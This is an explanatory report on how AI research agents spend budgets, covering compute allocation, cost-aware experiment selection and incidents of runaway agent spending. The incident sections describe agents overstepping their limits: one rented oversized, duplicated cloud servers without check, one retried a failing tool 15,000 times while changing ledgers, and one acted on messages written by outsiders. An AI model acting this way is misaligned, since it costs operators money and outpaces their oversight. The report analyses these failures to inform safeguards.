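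The last row shows that extra time may not help when agents score their own solutions: two more days of computing produced no improvement. A programming error or a lucky split of the data could make a bad solution look excellent, and the search then built on it. The full system instead scored every solution on the same hidden data.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed number of GPU-hours, *C*, between more agents and more time. They fitted a curve to their results and found that the best number of agents is

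> *N** = √(γ*C*/β)

rounded to a whole number, where γ describes how quickly results improve with time and β how quickly they improve with more agents. With the values for Gemini 3.0 (2.631 and 4.854), 24 GPU-hours should go to four agents for six hours each. The exact division isn't critical, since the fitted curve gives a rank of about 61 for this plan, 60 for eight agents working three hours and 57 for one agent working all day. It also depends on the model. Gemini 3.1 has a much lower γ (0.481), and the same formula then recommends two agents for 12 hours. The calculation covers GPU-hours only and leaves out the price of the model's tokens.

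Running experiments in parallel doesn't help every agent. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave their agent a tool for starting several jobs at once and checking on them later. In one run, it started three jobs, saw that their logs were empty and cancelled all of them after 52 minutes. With the tool, the agent averaged 13% of the original papers' scores across the five tasks, compared with 39% without it. The result probably differs from AIRA2's because AIRA2's central program handed out the work, so no agent had to keep track of several unfinished jobs.

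### What $300 buys on an Erdős problem

*FrontierMath Erdős* shows how much a score can depend on spending. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures drawn from the unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. An attempt could use up to $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none.

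An agent spends some of its budget translating its argument into Lean rather than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an 18-page proof of another Erdős problem that grew to 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because it relied on a result that nobody had yet translated. An agent could therefore find a correct proof and still run out of money before finishing the translation.

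With a limit of $200, Astra would have run out of money before reaching either of its solutions and would have scored zero, unless it had worked faster. A metering mistake also let it spend more than $300 in some attempts. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom metered it at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, and the attempts that reached the $300 limit had really spent between $545 and $572. In one attempt, Astra disproved a third conjecture for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left that result out of the official score.

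That single run gives a small curve, with no solutions at $200, two at $300 and three at about $545. The curve is distorted because the agent could check its budget, but the figure displayed was wrong. When it had spent $300, the display showed about $160. If the display had shown that the money was nearly gone, the agent might have stopped exploring and tried to finish a proof.

Adamczewski and Bloom also made many further attempts with the same model. Counting all of them, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures, at a total cost of more than $220,000. They estimate that the benchmark run cost roughly $20,000. The total was about 11 times that amount, for two and a half times as many solutions, though the extra spending may not explain the extra solutions.

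The extra attempts can't support that conclusion, because they used different budgets and different versions of the agent, and some conjectures got more attempts than others. Some of the money went to conjectures that Astra had already solved. It disproved one of them in all six attempts, at costs ranging from $47 to $271. It solved two others in only one of three attempts each, so luck also played a part. It made 172 attempts on another 56 conjectures and solved none of them.

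The comparison's starting point of $20,000 is also doubtful. It matches 68 attempts at $300 each, but at Astra's real prices the 65 attempts that found nothing must have cost at least $35,000 in total. A proper curve would require the same agent to attempt every conjecture several times at each of several limits, which would be expensive. Adamczewski and Bloom say they would welcome such a study.

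Other people have since solved some of the conjectures that Astra failed to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October. Many of those solutions were in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The page doesn't give their cost, so we can't tell from them how much more spending would have been needed.

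## How should an agent decide which experiment is worth its cost?

An agent should run an experiment when the result is likely to improve its later choices by more than the experiment costs, and when nothing else it could buy with the same money would help more. A common rule ranks experiments by expected gain divided by price. The rule is easy to compute, but it ignores how much budget is left, so an agent can buy a cheap experiment and then be unable to afford the one it needed most. Most of the evidence on better rules comes from simulations and software tasks.

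### What an experiment is worth

*Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as a repeated choice in which the agent has a record of past results and a set of feasible, safe experiments, each with its own cost and an uncertain result. If the experiments are separate trials, such as one recipe and one measured conductivity, picking the best next one is often good enough. Planning several steps ahead matters more when one step affects the next, for example when a cheap test decides which samples get an expensive one.

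The value of a result depends on what the agent would do with it. Suppose the film group has two recipes left and can send only one to a factory trial. If the agent would send the first recipe whatever the next measurement showed, that measurement is worth nothing for this decision. Measuring a reference film of known conductivity can't set a new record, but it may reveal a broken probe before the agent wastes the next ten runs.

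### Expected improvement and its price

Bayesian optimisation is a standard method for choosing expensive experiments. A program fits a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For any untested recipe *x*, the model gives a predicted result μ(*x*) and a standard deviation σ(*x*), which is usually small near tested recipes and large far from them. An acquisition function turns these two numbers into a score. The program runs the experiment with the highest score, then refits the model with the new result included.

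Expected improvement is one of the oldest acquisition functions. The mathematician Jonas Mockus and his colleagues introduced it in the 1970s. If *f*\* is the best result so far, the expected improvement of recipe *x* is

> EI(*x*) = E[max(0, *f*(*x*) − *f*\*)] = (μ(*x*) − *f*\*) Φ(*z*) + σ(*x*) φ(*z*), with *z* = (μ(*x*) − *f*\*)/σ(*x*)

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and φ(*z*) is the height of the normal curve at *z*. A result below the record counts as zero, because the group still has its old recipe.

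Suppose the best film so far scores 100. The model predicts 102 for recipe P, with a standard deviation of 2, and 98 for recipe Q, with a standard deviation of 10. The expected improvement is 2.2 for P and 3.1 for Q. Q's prediction is lower but more uncertain, so Q has a better chance of beating the record by a lot.

Expected improvement ignores price. In 2012 Jasper Snoek, Hugo Larochelle and Ryan Adams proposed dividing it by the expected running time, in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, because some training runs take much longer than others. With *c*(*x*) for the cost of an experiment, the general rule is to choose the *x* with the highest

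> EI(*x*) / *c*(*x*)

If P costs $15 and Q costs $30, P offers 0.14 points per dollar and Q offers 0.10, so the agent would now choose P.

### A cheap purchase that rules out a better one

Choosing experiments by their ratio of gain to cost can lead an agent badly wrong when the budget is small. Suppose the agent has 8 units to spend. Experiment A costs 1 unit and gains 2 the first time, but the gain halves with each repeat. Experiment B costs 8 units and gains 10. The agent would run A first because its ratio is higher, which leaves too little for B, and spending the rest of the budget on A would bring the total gain to just under 4.

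Suppose an agent has a budget of 8 and always chooses the experiment with the highest gain per unit of cost. Experiment A costs 1 and gains 2 points the first time, then half as much with each repeat. Experiment B costs 8 and gains 10 points, or 1.25 per unit. The agent runs A first. Repeating A would gain only 1 point per unit, so B now ranks higher, but the agent has only 7 left. It can only keep running A, and after eight runs it has gained about 3.98 points in total, compared with the 10 it would have gained by running B at the start.

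The loss can be much larger. If the budget were 100, and B cost 100 and gained 199, an agent following the rule would still choose A first and end with less than 4. The problem also depends heavily on the exact budget. With 9 units in the original example, the agent would buy A once and then B, for a total of 12, which is the best possible.

Ignoring the price would have worked with 8 units, but it doesn't work in general. If B gained only 3, an agent that ignored prices would still buy it, even though buying A eight times would gain more.

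### Looking ahead

A better rule compares what the agent could achieve with its whole budget after each possible purchase. Write *b* for the budget left, *D* for the results so far, *g*(*x*) for the gain from experiment *x* and *D*′ for the results including the new one. The best achievable total is

> *V*(*b*, *D*) = max over *x* with *c*(*x*) ≤ *b* of E[ *g*(*x*) + *V*(*b* − *c*(*x*), *D*′) ]

and *V* is zero when the agent can't afford anything. In the example, buying A first leads to a total of 3.98 and buying B first leads to 10, so the agent buys B. The formula also captures the value of information, because a result that gains nothing now can lead to better choices later.

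The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical. With ten possible experiments and ten possible results for each, there are 100 branches per step and ten billion after five steps. One shortcut, called a rollout, simulates only one continuation for each possible first purchase. It assumes the agent will follow the ratio rule from then on, adds up the simulated gains and picks the first purchase with the highest total, which is enough to choose B here. INTENT also simulates a plan before paying, but it checks whether the plan is affordable, not which plan would gain the most.

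Starting with the ratio and gradually reducing the influence of price as the money runs out would be simpler, but it wouldn't help here because the agent makes its mistake on the first purchase, when price still has its full influence. Lookahead also has weaknesses, since the model's predictions become less reliable with each simulated step and the plan depends on accurate prices.

### A rough measurement or an exact one

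The same choice arises within a single experiment when a laboratory can measure a sample in two ways. Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, propose a rule for a laboratory that prints metal parts. Within one family of alloys, a model can use a quick hardness test to predict tensile strength, the pull a metal can take before it breaks. The model also estimates the uncertainty of its prediction. The agent accepts the prediction if the uncertainty is low and otherwise orders the slower tensile test.

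Hur and Lee presented this as a plan at a workshop in July 2026. They are still building the laboratory and do not report any results or a number for the threshold.

The right threshold for testing probably depends on more than uncertainty. Suppose a part has to withstand 500 megapascals, a tensile test costs $100, and wrongly accepting or rejecting a part costs $1,000. A hardness test predicts a strength of 520 for one part and 502 for another, both with a standard deviation of 10, so a threshold based on uncertainty alone would treat them the same. But the first part has about a 2% chance of falling short, and the second about 42%. Accepting them untested would carry expected losses of about $23 and $420, so only the second part is worth testing.

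The agent could also be confident and wrong. Hur and Lee warn that a hardness test can't detect hidden pores that make a part break early. The laboratory could guard against this by sending a few randomly chosen parts for the tensile test even when the model is confident. Without these checks, the agent would have no data from cases where the cheap test fails.

A simulation gives some evidence on how to divide a budget between rough and exact measurements. Bravo-Abad (2026), in *CADAQUES*, used the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. A program had ten seconds of computing time to find the temperature at which an infinitely large grid loses its magnetic order. Physicists know the exact value (about 2.269 in the model's units), so Bravo-Abad could check the program's answers. The program could simulate a small grid in about 40 milliseconds and get a noisy result,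 or a larger grid in about 145 milliseconds and get a better one. Each strategy for dividing the time had ten attempts.

| Strategy | Median error | Largest error | Attempts off by more than 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact measurements throughout | 0.116 | 0.685 | 4 of 10 |
| Rough measurements throughout | 0.068 | 0.130 | 0 of 10 |
| Rough for half the budget, then exact near the best result | 0.067 | 0.098 | 0 of 10 |

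The exact strategy had the budget for only about 70 measurements, so it covered the temperature range thinly and a single misleading value did more damage. Starting with rough measurements was clearly better in this test. It is unclear whether finishing with exact ones also helped, because the difference between the last two rows is small for ten attempts. Finishing with exact measurements would probably help with a larger budget, because a small grid shifts the apparent temperature by roughly 0.05 to 0.1, and repeating the rough measurement doesn't remove that error.

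### Charging for the decision itself

Choosing an experiment also takes time and money, which many comparisons leave out. The open-source software CADAQUES charges planning and experiments to the same budget. The budget has separate components for seconds, processor hours, euros and model tokens, and the user can cap any of them.

In each round, the software times the planner's choice of experiment and charges the cost of planning to the budget. It then gets the experiment's estimated cost and checks that every capped component of the budget can cover it. If so, it runs the experiment and charges the actual cost. An experiment that costs more than its estimate can still push spending over a cap. Bravo-Abad sets no exchange rate between the components because the right rate differs between laboratories. The ratio rule needs cost as a single number, so an agent using it would have to choose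 a rate.

Bravo-Abad compared three planners on the Ising task, again with ten seconds each. One used expected improvement, one searched near its best result in ever smaller steps, and one picked temperatures at random. The expected-improvement planner used 3.2% of its budget on planning and had a median error of 0.086. The random planner used 0.05% and had a median error of 0.069, while the local search had a median error of 0.425. None of the differences in error was statistically significant with ten attempts per planner.

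The extra planning therefore brought no visible benefit here. In three of its ten attempts, the expected-improvement planner missed the right temperature by more than 0.6. Noise can produce a falsely high measurement that becomes the record *f*\*, which the planner then tries to beat. Bravo-Abad used a basic version of the planner that doesn't correct for noise, and one that does might well have done better.

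The estimates of how much budget measurements would use were also far too low. Bravo-Abad deliberately kept estimates from a different computer, and a typical measurement used about 7.5 times its estimate. If every estimate is off by the same factor, the ranking under the ratio rule doesn't change. But the error would badly mislead a planner that looks ahead, which would plan for about 7.5 times as many measurements as its budget allowed.

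CADAQUES hasn't yet been tried with a language model as the planner, or with a real instrument. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for both. Its agent takes a goal in ordinary language and has a specialist model write a program that runs Bayesian optimisation. The program repeats the routine steps, and the agent intervenes when something needs interpretation or repair. The table shows what the model calls cost in six campaigns, with the last column calculated from the other two.

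| Campaign | Type of experiment | Experiments attempted | Cost of model calls | Model cost per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphine ligands | Calculation | 48 | $7.08 | $0.15 |
| Light-emitting molecules | Calculation | 44 | $13.01 | $0.30 |
| Cobalt catalysts | Calculation | 14 | $53.29 | $3.81 |
| Crystals for separating xenon and krypton | Calculation | 80 | $11.44 | $0.14 |
| Liquid mixtures | Real equipment | 28 | $15.45 | $0.55 |
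| Flow chemistry | Real equipment | 26 | $109.55 | $4.21 |

The cost of deciding varied about thirtyfold per experiment. The cobalt campaign was expensive partly because the agent had to coordinate several services, and eight of its 14 calculations failed. In the crystal campaign, the program judged each candidate by the shape of its pores, without simulating how gases behave inside it. This took little scientific computing, so the $11.44 for model calls was probably a large part of the total cost.

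Some of that money paid for a useful decision. The agent noticed that only 420 of the 2,800 combinations in its search could form a valid crystal. It stopped spending on that version of the problem, kept the earlier results, and switched to a list of compatible parts. The best score rose only slightly, from 0.487 to 0.502, but later experiments no longer tested crystals that couldn't exist.

In the liquid-mixture campaign, mishandling failed experiments wasted real measurements. The agent was looking for a mixture of ethanol and detergent whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle of 65 degrees. Its program recorded every failed experiment as 180 degrees, the worst possible result. After one mixture with 60% ethanol could not be prepared, the program's next eight suggestions all contained less than 20% ethanol. The best result, 67.8 degrees, eventually came from the highest ethanol level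 the equipment could make. The agent found the mistake itself and began treating failed measurements as missing data.

In the five-day flow-chemistry campaign, the agent raised the yield of a reaction from 30% to 58.8% in 23 valid experiments. An earlier campaign, in which people directed the optimisation, reached 70.9% in 50 experiments. The agent's model calls cost more than the chemicals, but its campaign was still 13% cheaper overall than the earlier one and used 39% as much starting material.

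Those savings came mainly from stopping earlier. When Möller and colleagues compared the two campaigns at the same spending on consumables, the human-directed one was ahead, at 63.9%. The agent did find conditions that used less reagent per unit of product, which could matter more in production than yield. One comparison of one reaction can't show which approach is generally better value.

A separate test on recorded data gives a rough idea of when more planning saves money. Möller and colleagues had agents search a table of 1,728 measured reactions, with 60 lookups each. Having a specialist write the program cost an average of $1.61 per run, compared with $0.83 when the main agent wrote it. With the specialist, the agent first reached a 90% yield after an average of 25 lookups, compared with 38 without it. If each reaction cost $15 in a real laboratory, running 13 fewer would save about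 $200 for an extra 78 cents. But each setup had only three runs, and the agent without the specialist did slightly better on another measure, the average of the best yield so far.

### Experiments that separate rival explanations

Expected improvement suits an agent that wants the best recipe. An agent that wants to know why something happens may need a different experiment. Suppose it has two theories of how fast an enzyme works. In both, the rate rises with the concentration *S* of the substance the enzyme acts on, but in one theory a high concentration also blocks the enzyme. With invented constants, the theories predict

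> *f*₁(*S*) = 10*S*/(1 + *S*)
>
> *f*₂(*S*) = 10*S*/(1 + *S* + *S*²/10)

At a concentration of 0.5, the two theories' predicted rates are 3.33 and 3.28, so even a careful measurement may not separate them. At 20, the predicted rates are 9.52 and 3.28, so a single measurement could rule out one of the theories.

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chooses experiments based on its confidence in a main hypothesis. A small language model proposes many possible mechanisms, and a larger one selects the main hypothesis, some alternatives and the conditions that might distinguish them. While confidence is low, the agent runs the experiment for which the hypotheses' predictions differ most. Once confidence is high, it chooses experiments that improve the estimates of the constants. It tests confidence by refitting the hypothesis to random resamples of the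 data and checking whether the answer stays the same.

All the experiments were simulated and free of measurement noise. On NewtonBench, a set of altered physical laws, the agent recovered the correct form of the law in 67.6% of tasks, compared with 24.5% for the best alternative. It recovered 31.1% of 45 gene networks exactly, compared with 6.7% for the best alternative. On 57 enzyme tasks, it solved only two more than the best alternative (35.1% to 31.6%). That alternative was Bayesian experimental design, which chooses experiments to reduce uncertainty among a fixed set of models. It did better than the agent on the easy enzyme tasks, which used textbook mechanisms, but solved none of the hard ones. An agent whose candidate models already include the right one may therefore gain little from a language model's suggestions.

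Kabra and colleagues also estimated how many experiments other methods needed to match their agent. The strongest methods that chose their own experiments needed 2.6 to 3.1 times as many on NewtonBench, 2.3 to 2.5 times as many on the enzyme tasks and 3.9 to 4.6 times as many on the gene networks. Language models working without this selection method needed 5.2 to 14.4 times as many. The agent seems to need fewer experiments than the other methods, but how many fewer is less clear. These figures don't fit well with another result in the paper, in which the second-best method failed to catch up on NewtonBench and the gene networks even with five times as many experiments.

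The agent also assumes that every experiment costs the same. In a laboratory, a measurement at a concentration of 20 might use forty times as much material as one at 0.5. It would still be the better choice here, because the predictions differ by about 6.2 instead of 0.05. If the difference were smaller, the agent would have to weigh it against the cost of the measurement, and also consider the cost of generating the hypotheses.

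### Dividing effort among research plans

An agent doing open-ended research has to choose between plans that may each involve many experiments. *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai et al., 2026) tested a system in which one model writes and revises plans and a coding agent carries them out. The two share a budget of 1.5 million tokens, so writing another plan leaves fewer tokens for testing the existing ones.

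The plans form a tree in which each new plan revises an earlier one. The value of a branch is the average score of its tested plans, excluding those the program dropped for scoring well below their parent. The program chooses between branches with the rule that Li and colleagues used for tool calls, so it explores widely at first and favours the best branches as the budget runs down. If it reaches an untested plan, the coding agent runs it, and if the plan has already been tested, the planning model writes up to three variations.

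Yu and colleagues compared PrimeScientist with autoresearch, which keeps or discards one change at a time. On 12 tasks that asked agents to rediscover published AI findings, PrimeScientist scored 0.774 on average with 13.3 attempts, while autoresearch scored 0.702 with 27. Much of the gain came from one task, and without it the scores were 0.753 and 0.727. On eight programming tasks, PrimeScientist averaged 0.482 and autoresearch 0.443, but the entire difference came from one task that autoresearch failed. Each system was run once per task.

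Halving the number of attempts didn't halve token use, because both systems had the same token limit and PrimeScientist used more of its tokens on planning or on longer attempts. This is worthwhile if each attempt also needs expensive GPU time or laboratory work, but Yu and colleagues didn't include those costs in the budget. They also capped attempts at 30. Autoresearch reached that cap on four of the 12 AI tasks, so it may have had tokens left on those tasks.

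It is less certain that adjusting to the remaining budget caused the improvement. On six tasks with a smaller model, the adaptive rule scored 0.537. Yu and colleagues also tested fixed values of the exponent that controls how strongly the program favours good branches. The system scored 0.502 with an exponent of 0, 0.452 with 3 and 0.507 with 10. A moderate preference would not be expected to do worse than both no preference and a very strong one, so luck may account for much of the variation. The adaptive rule was run only three times, and each fixed exponent only twice.

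PrimeScientist's rule considers the remaining budget but not the cost of each plan. Expected improvement per unit cost accounts for each plan's cost but ignores the remaining budget. If the gains of experiments A and B from the earlier example are used as branch values, PrimeScientist's rule would pick B first with a probability of 10/12, or 83%, even if B cost 9 units and the agent had only 8.

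## What happens when nothing stops an agent's spending in time?

When nothing stops an agent's spending in time, the loss is roughly the rate of spending multiplied by the time until someone intervenes. An agent can raise the rate by renting large machines, starting many jobs at once or repeating a call that keeps failing, and the person paying may not find out for a day. In May 2026, an agent trying to index a hobbyist network left its operator with a bill of $6,531.30 after about a day. Another agent spent about $50,000 in under an hour after it encountered a corrupted value in a company's accounts. Both cases come from commercial cloud computing, not from laboratories.

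### Five large servers for a hobbyist network

DN42 is a private network where volunteers practise the techniques used to run the internet's backbone. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a participant's account of an agent's attempt to scan the network. On 9 May the agent posted a request on DN42's code-hosting site. It wrote that its user wanted it to join DN42 and build an index of the network, and that its key for Amazon Web Services (AWS) would expire the following week. It also asked an administrator to register it, because its instructions prevented it from writing code in repositories.

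InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes an agent whose operator gave it a goal, a deadline and full access to an AWS account. The agent chose five servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a connection of 22.5 gigabits per second, along with several supporting services. This setup was meant to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case a server failed. The agent then submitted its deployment template repeatedly, which created duplicates of the whole setup. The operator required the agent to get permission to write a registration file, which costs nothing, but not to rent servers.

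Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough. DN42's main IPv4 range has about 262,000 addresses, and a program sending a modest 1,000 probes a second could try 100 ports on each in about seven hours, so the extra speed was unnecessary. It would not have helped with the IPv6 range either, which has about 10³⁶ addresses, too many for any number of servers to scan. Faster scanning would also have been unwelcome, because most DN42 nodes run on small servers. Lan Tian explains that members generally accept scans if the person running them announces them first, lets others opt out and keeps to a reasonable rate.

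The five servers can't account for most of the bill. At an assumed $2 an hour each, they would have cost about $240 a day. The rest must have come from the duplicates, the supporting services and network traffic. Traffic alone could have been expensive, since sending 20 gigabits a second would cost about $450 an hour at 5 cents per gigabyte.

The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card. AWS later agreed to cut the bill by 71%, to $1,894. The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed", according to chat logs that Lan Tian published. A better agent might well have chosen a smaller server, but if it hadn't, the operator would still have had no timely warning.

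### Rate times delay

If an agent spends at an average rate *r*, and the spending continues for a time *d*, the loss is

> *L* = *r* × *d*

The DN42 bill averages about $272 an hour over 24 hours. If someone had stopped the agent after ten minutes at that rate, the loss would have been about $45.

The delay includes the time before a cost appears in the record, the time before somebody reads the record and the time needed to shut everything down. InfoQ reports that AWS's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, and that AWS's budget alerts rely on the same data. Lowering the alert threshold therefore helps very little. At $272 an hour, an agent would pass a $100 threshold in 22 minutes, but the alert might arrive a day later, when the total had reached about $6,630. With a $10 threshold, the total would be about $6,540.

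AWS records a server's launch in a separate log within minutes, but the server's cost may not appear in the billing data until the next day. An alert on the launch could have reached the DN42 operator almost a day before the charge did, and a control that blocked the purchase would have taken effect immediately.

Parallel work raises the rate of spending without shortening the delay. With *n* machines that each cost *c* an hour and a delay of *d* hours, the loss is *n* × *c* × *d*. If a research agent rents one graphics processor at $2 an hour and nobody notices a mistake for a day, the mistake costs $48. If the agent starts 50 sub-agents, each with its own processor, the same mistake costs $2,400. An agent can rent all 50 machines within minutes, whereas a person renting them by hand would have more time to notice the mistake.

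The loss grows faster still if the agent keeps adding machines. Suppose an agent deploys another set of servers at the start of every hour, each set costs $10 an hour, and the agent never removes the old ones. It spends $10 in the first hour, $20 in the second and $240 in the 24th. The total after *d* hours is

> *L* = 10 × *d*(*d* + 1)/2

which comes to $3,000 after 24 hours but only $780 after 12. Halving the delay would avoid about three-quarters of the loss, whereas it would avoid only half if the rate were constant. The DN42 agent also duplicated its servers, so the average of $272 an hour probably hides a lower rate at the start and a higher one later.

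### Fifteen thousand calls over one bad value

The accounting case, which involved no attacker, comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's cybersecurity subsidiary Mandiant. According to Help Net Security's summary, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), the agent made more than 15,000 expensive calls in less than an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted business transactions that were under way.

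*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives more detail. A financial-services company had deployed the agent to resolve discrepancies in its ledger and let it read and change internal billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a null normally marks missing data) and called a formatting tool to deal with the record, but the tool failed. The agent then repeatedly tried to force a correction, and each attempt added more paid calls. Churchill runs a company that operates its own agents and is retelling Mandiant's case, so his article isn't independent confirmation of it.

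The figures work out to more than four calls a second, at an average of about $3.30 each. A model usually takes longer than a quarter of a second to answer, so several calls were probably running at once. The price is high for a single model call, so the agent may have been sending very long inputs or paying for some other expensive service.

Retries can become more expensive as they continue, because a scaffold usually adds each failed attempt to the model's next input. Suppose the first input has *a* tokens and each failure adds *b* more. Over *n* attempts, the model reads

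> *n* × *a* + *b* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens in total. With a first input of 10,000 tokens and 2,000 more for each failure, 100 attempts use 10.9 million input tokens. If the input had stayed the same length, they would have used 1 million. Many scaffolds limit this growth by summarising old material, and some providers charge less for repeated input.

Trying again is sensible when an error may be temporary, such as a lost connection. It can't work when the same bad value will make the same tool fail every time. The agent may not know at first which kind of error it faces, but each failure is evidence. Suppose 90% of errors are temporary, and a retry clears a temporary error half the time. After *n* failed retries, the probability that the error is temporary is

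> *P* = (0.9 × 0.5ⁿ) / (0.9 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.1)

This probability falls to 22% after five failed retries and below 1% after ten. Even an agent that started out quite optimistic should therefore have given up long before its 15,000th call. The agent went wrong by treating every error as a reason to continue, without taking the earlier errors into account.

Churchill argues that an agent should stop and ask a person when it meets an error it can't resolve, but it's hard to know which errors those are. The TabPFN agent in the six-day research runs found out why its rented machines kept crashing and fixed the problem, which it couldn't have done if it had stopped at the first crash. A more practical rule might let an agent continue while its attempts produce new information, and make it stop after a few fail in the same way.

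Churchill also says adversarial testing wouldn't have caught the problem, because there was no adversary. That may be true, but ordinary testing could have caught it, since it is easy to put a corrupted value into a test ledger and see what the agent does. The company could also have let the agent propose corrections but not apply them. That restriction wouldn't have prevented the bill, but it would probably have protected the transactions, whose disruption isn't included in the $50,000.

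### A bad purchase, a loop or an attacker

A large bill can result from a misjudged purchase, a loop or an attack, and each leaves different signs. A misjudged purchase may produce no errors, and the job may even finish, so somebody has to compare the purchase with the task to see the problem. A loop leaves a long series of similar calls with no progress between them, which a simple counter could detect within seconds.

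An attacker can spend an agent's budget by giving the agent pointless work or by stealing the credentials it uses to pay. Stolen credentials let the attacker spend the money without using the agent, so the agent's own records may look normal and a limit built into its scaffold wouldn't apply.

The spending in the DN42 case had more than one cause. The agent chose servers that were far too large and then deployed them repeatedly. Lan Tian describes how members of the network also deliberately wasted its tokens and AWS traffic once they learned what it was trying to do. They had no access to the operator's account, but they could do this just by writing to the agent, which acted on what they wrote.

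Security specialists use the term "unbounded consumption" for cases where a system's users, or its own mistakes, can consume resources without an effective limit. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* reports that the security company Forcepoint found that one simple request to an agent can trigger tens or hundreds of further operations. If each operation costs 5 cents, a request that triggers 200 of them costs $10, and a thousand such requests cost $10,000. Forcepoint also warns that existing security systems are unlikely to detect an accidental overrun, because it involves no intruder. Its researcher Jyotika Singh adds that security teams rarely watch cloud bills, while finance teams rarely look at how agents are designed.

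### Stolen keys

Stolen keys have caused larger losses than the DN42 agent did. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its access keys and ran up a $14,000 charge in one day by using Claude models through its account. The agency had planned to use only Haiku, a cheaper Claude model, and expected to pay less than $100, but its keys worked for every model on the service.

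Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, received a Google Cloud bill of more than $18,000 despite having a $7 budget. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that someone found a key he had forgotten in a published project and made more than 60,000 requests overnight. The bill was more than 2,500 times his budget and about 13 times a $1,400 spending cap.

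The case closest to research computing happened at METR, which tests what AI agents can do. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that an attacker obtained a model key through an exposed agent dashboard and used it for about three weeks. METR estimated that the credits used would have been worth about $600,000.

The table compares these cases with the two agent failures. The hourly rates are calculated from the reported totals, assuming "overnight" means eight hours.

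| Case | Main cause | Loss | Duration | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 | Oversized and duplicated servers | $6,531, later reduced | About a day | $272 |
| Accounting agent | Retry loop | About $50,000 | Under an hour | More than $50,000 |
| Three-person agency | Stolen keys | $14,000 | A day | $583 |
| Davies | Exposed key | About $18,400 | Overnight | $2,300 |
| METR | Stolen key | About $600,000 in credits | About three weeks | $1,190 |

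The accounting agent spent money at least 40 times as fast as METR's attacker, but METR's loss was 12 times as large because the spending went on for much longer. An hourly spending limit would have helped the accounting company most, while METR would have gained more from noticing the theft sooner.

Stolen access to AI models is now valuable enough to have its own market. Biometric Update reports that Google saw the average advertised price of an AI account more than double during 2026. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026) cites Google's figure of more than $100,000 a day in fraudulent charges from such attacks. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign in which Amazon found attackers using stolen keys to pay for the agents that looked for more keys.

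### How often this happens

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often agents overspend, because the number of agents that ran without trouble is unknown. The same is true of Khan's 63 confirmed overruns, which would be alarming out of 1,000 runs but would hardly matter out of 10 million. Dramatic bills are also more likely to be reported publicly. A company probably won't write about losing $300, though it may also prefer to keep a $300,000 loss private.

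Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 30 incidents in which agents disrupted services or physical systems, but it doesn't count runaway loops separately from other incidents, such as cloud outages and robotaxis that stopped and stranded their passengers. Cyera, Forcepoint and Google also all sell security products, which gives them a reason to emphasise the danger. Their reports are useful evidence that these failures occur and of how they develop, but weak evidence of how common they are.

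### What carries over to scientific computing

A research group that lets an agent rent cloud processors faces the same billing delay as the DN42 operator. Its jobs also tend to run at night and over weekends, when nobody is watching. Suppose an agent starts 64 training runs at 6 p.m. on Friday, each on a processor that costs $2 an hour, and an error in the data makes all of them worthless. If nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, the group has lost 63 hours at $128 an hour, or $8,064. The agent hasn't done anything strange, since running many variations at once is normal in machine learning.

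The conditions for a retry loop are also common in research. Data files have missing values, and simulations often fail, as more than half did in the cobalt-catalyst campaign. An agent that resubmitted every failed calculation without finding the cause could use a lot of computing time. A crashed job can cost money even if the agent does nothing, because a rented processor usually costs the same whether working or idle.

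University clusters often limit the loss by giving each group a fixed allocation of computing time and making jobs wait in a queue. The agent that Safdar and Saadeldin used could run only one experiment at a time, so it couldn't have multiplied its spending as the DN42 agent did. But if an agent uses up a year's allocation in a week, the group may not get a bill, but it will have no computing time for the rest of the year.

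## What further risks arise when agents use laboratories and human participants?

When an agent uses a laboratory or recruits people for a study, its mistakes can cause losses that nobody can undo. It can use up a sample that took weeks to make, damage an instrument that other groups need, create a hazard, or waste participants' time. In the projects described below, agents chose and interpreted experiments, while people did most of the preparation and approved the work. The reported losses are small, but they are weak evidence about agents that work with less supervision.

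### What a refund can't restore

A sample that a robot has contaminated can't be restored, whereas AWS could reduce the DN42 operator's bill. If the sample took three weeks to make, its owners have to wait another three weeks for a new one.

Physical losses can also happen all at once. An early alert about a runaway cloud job saves money, but a robot that drives a needle into a closed lid does all its damage in a second, so a check has to happen before the command runs.

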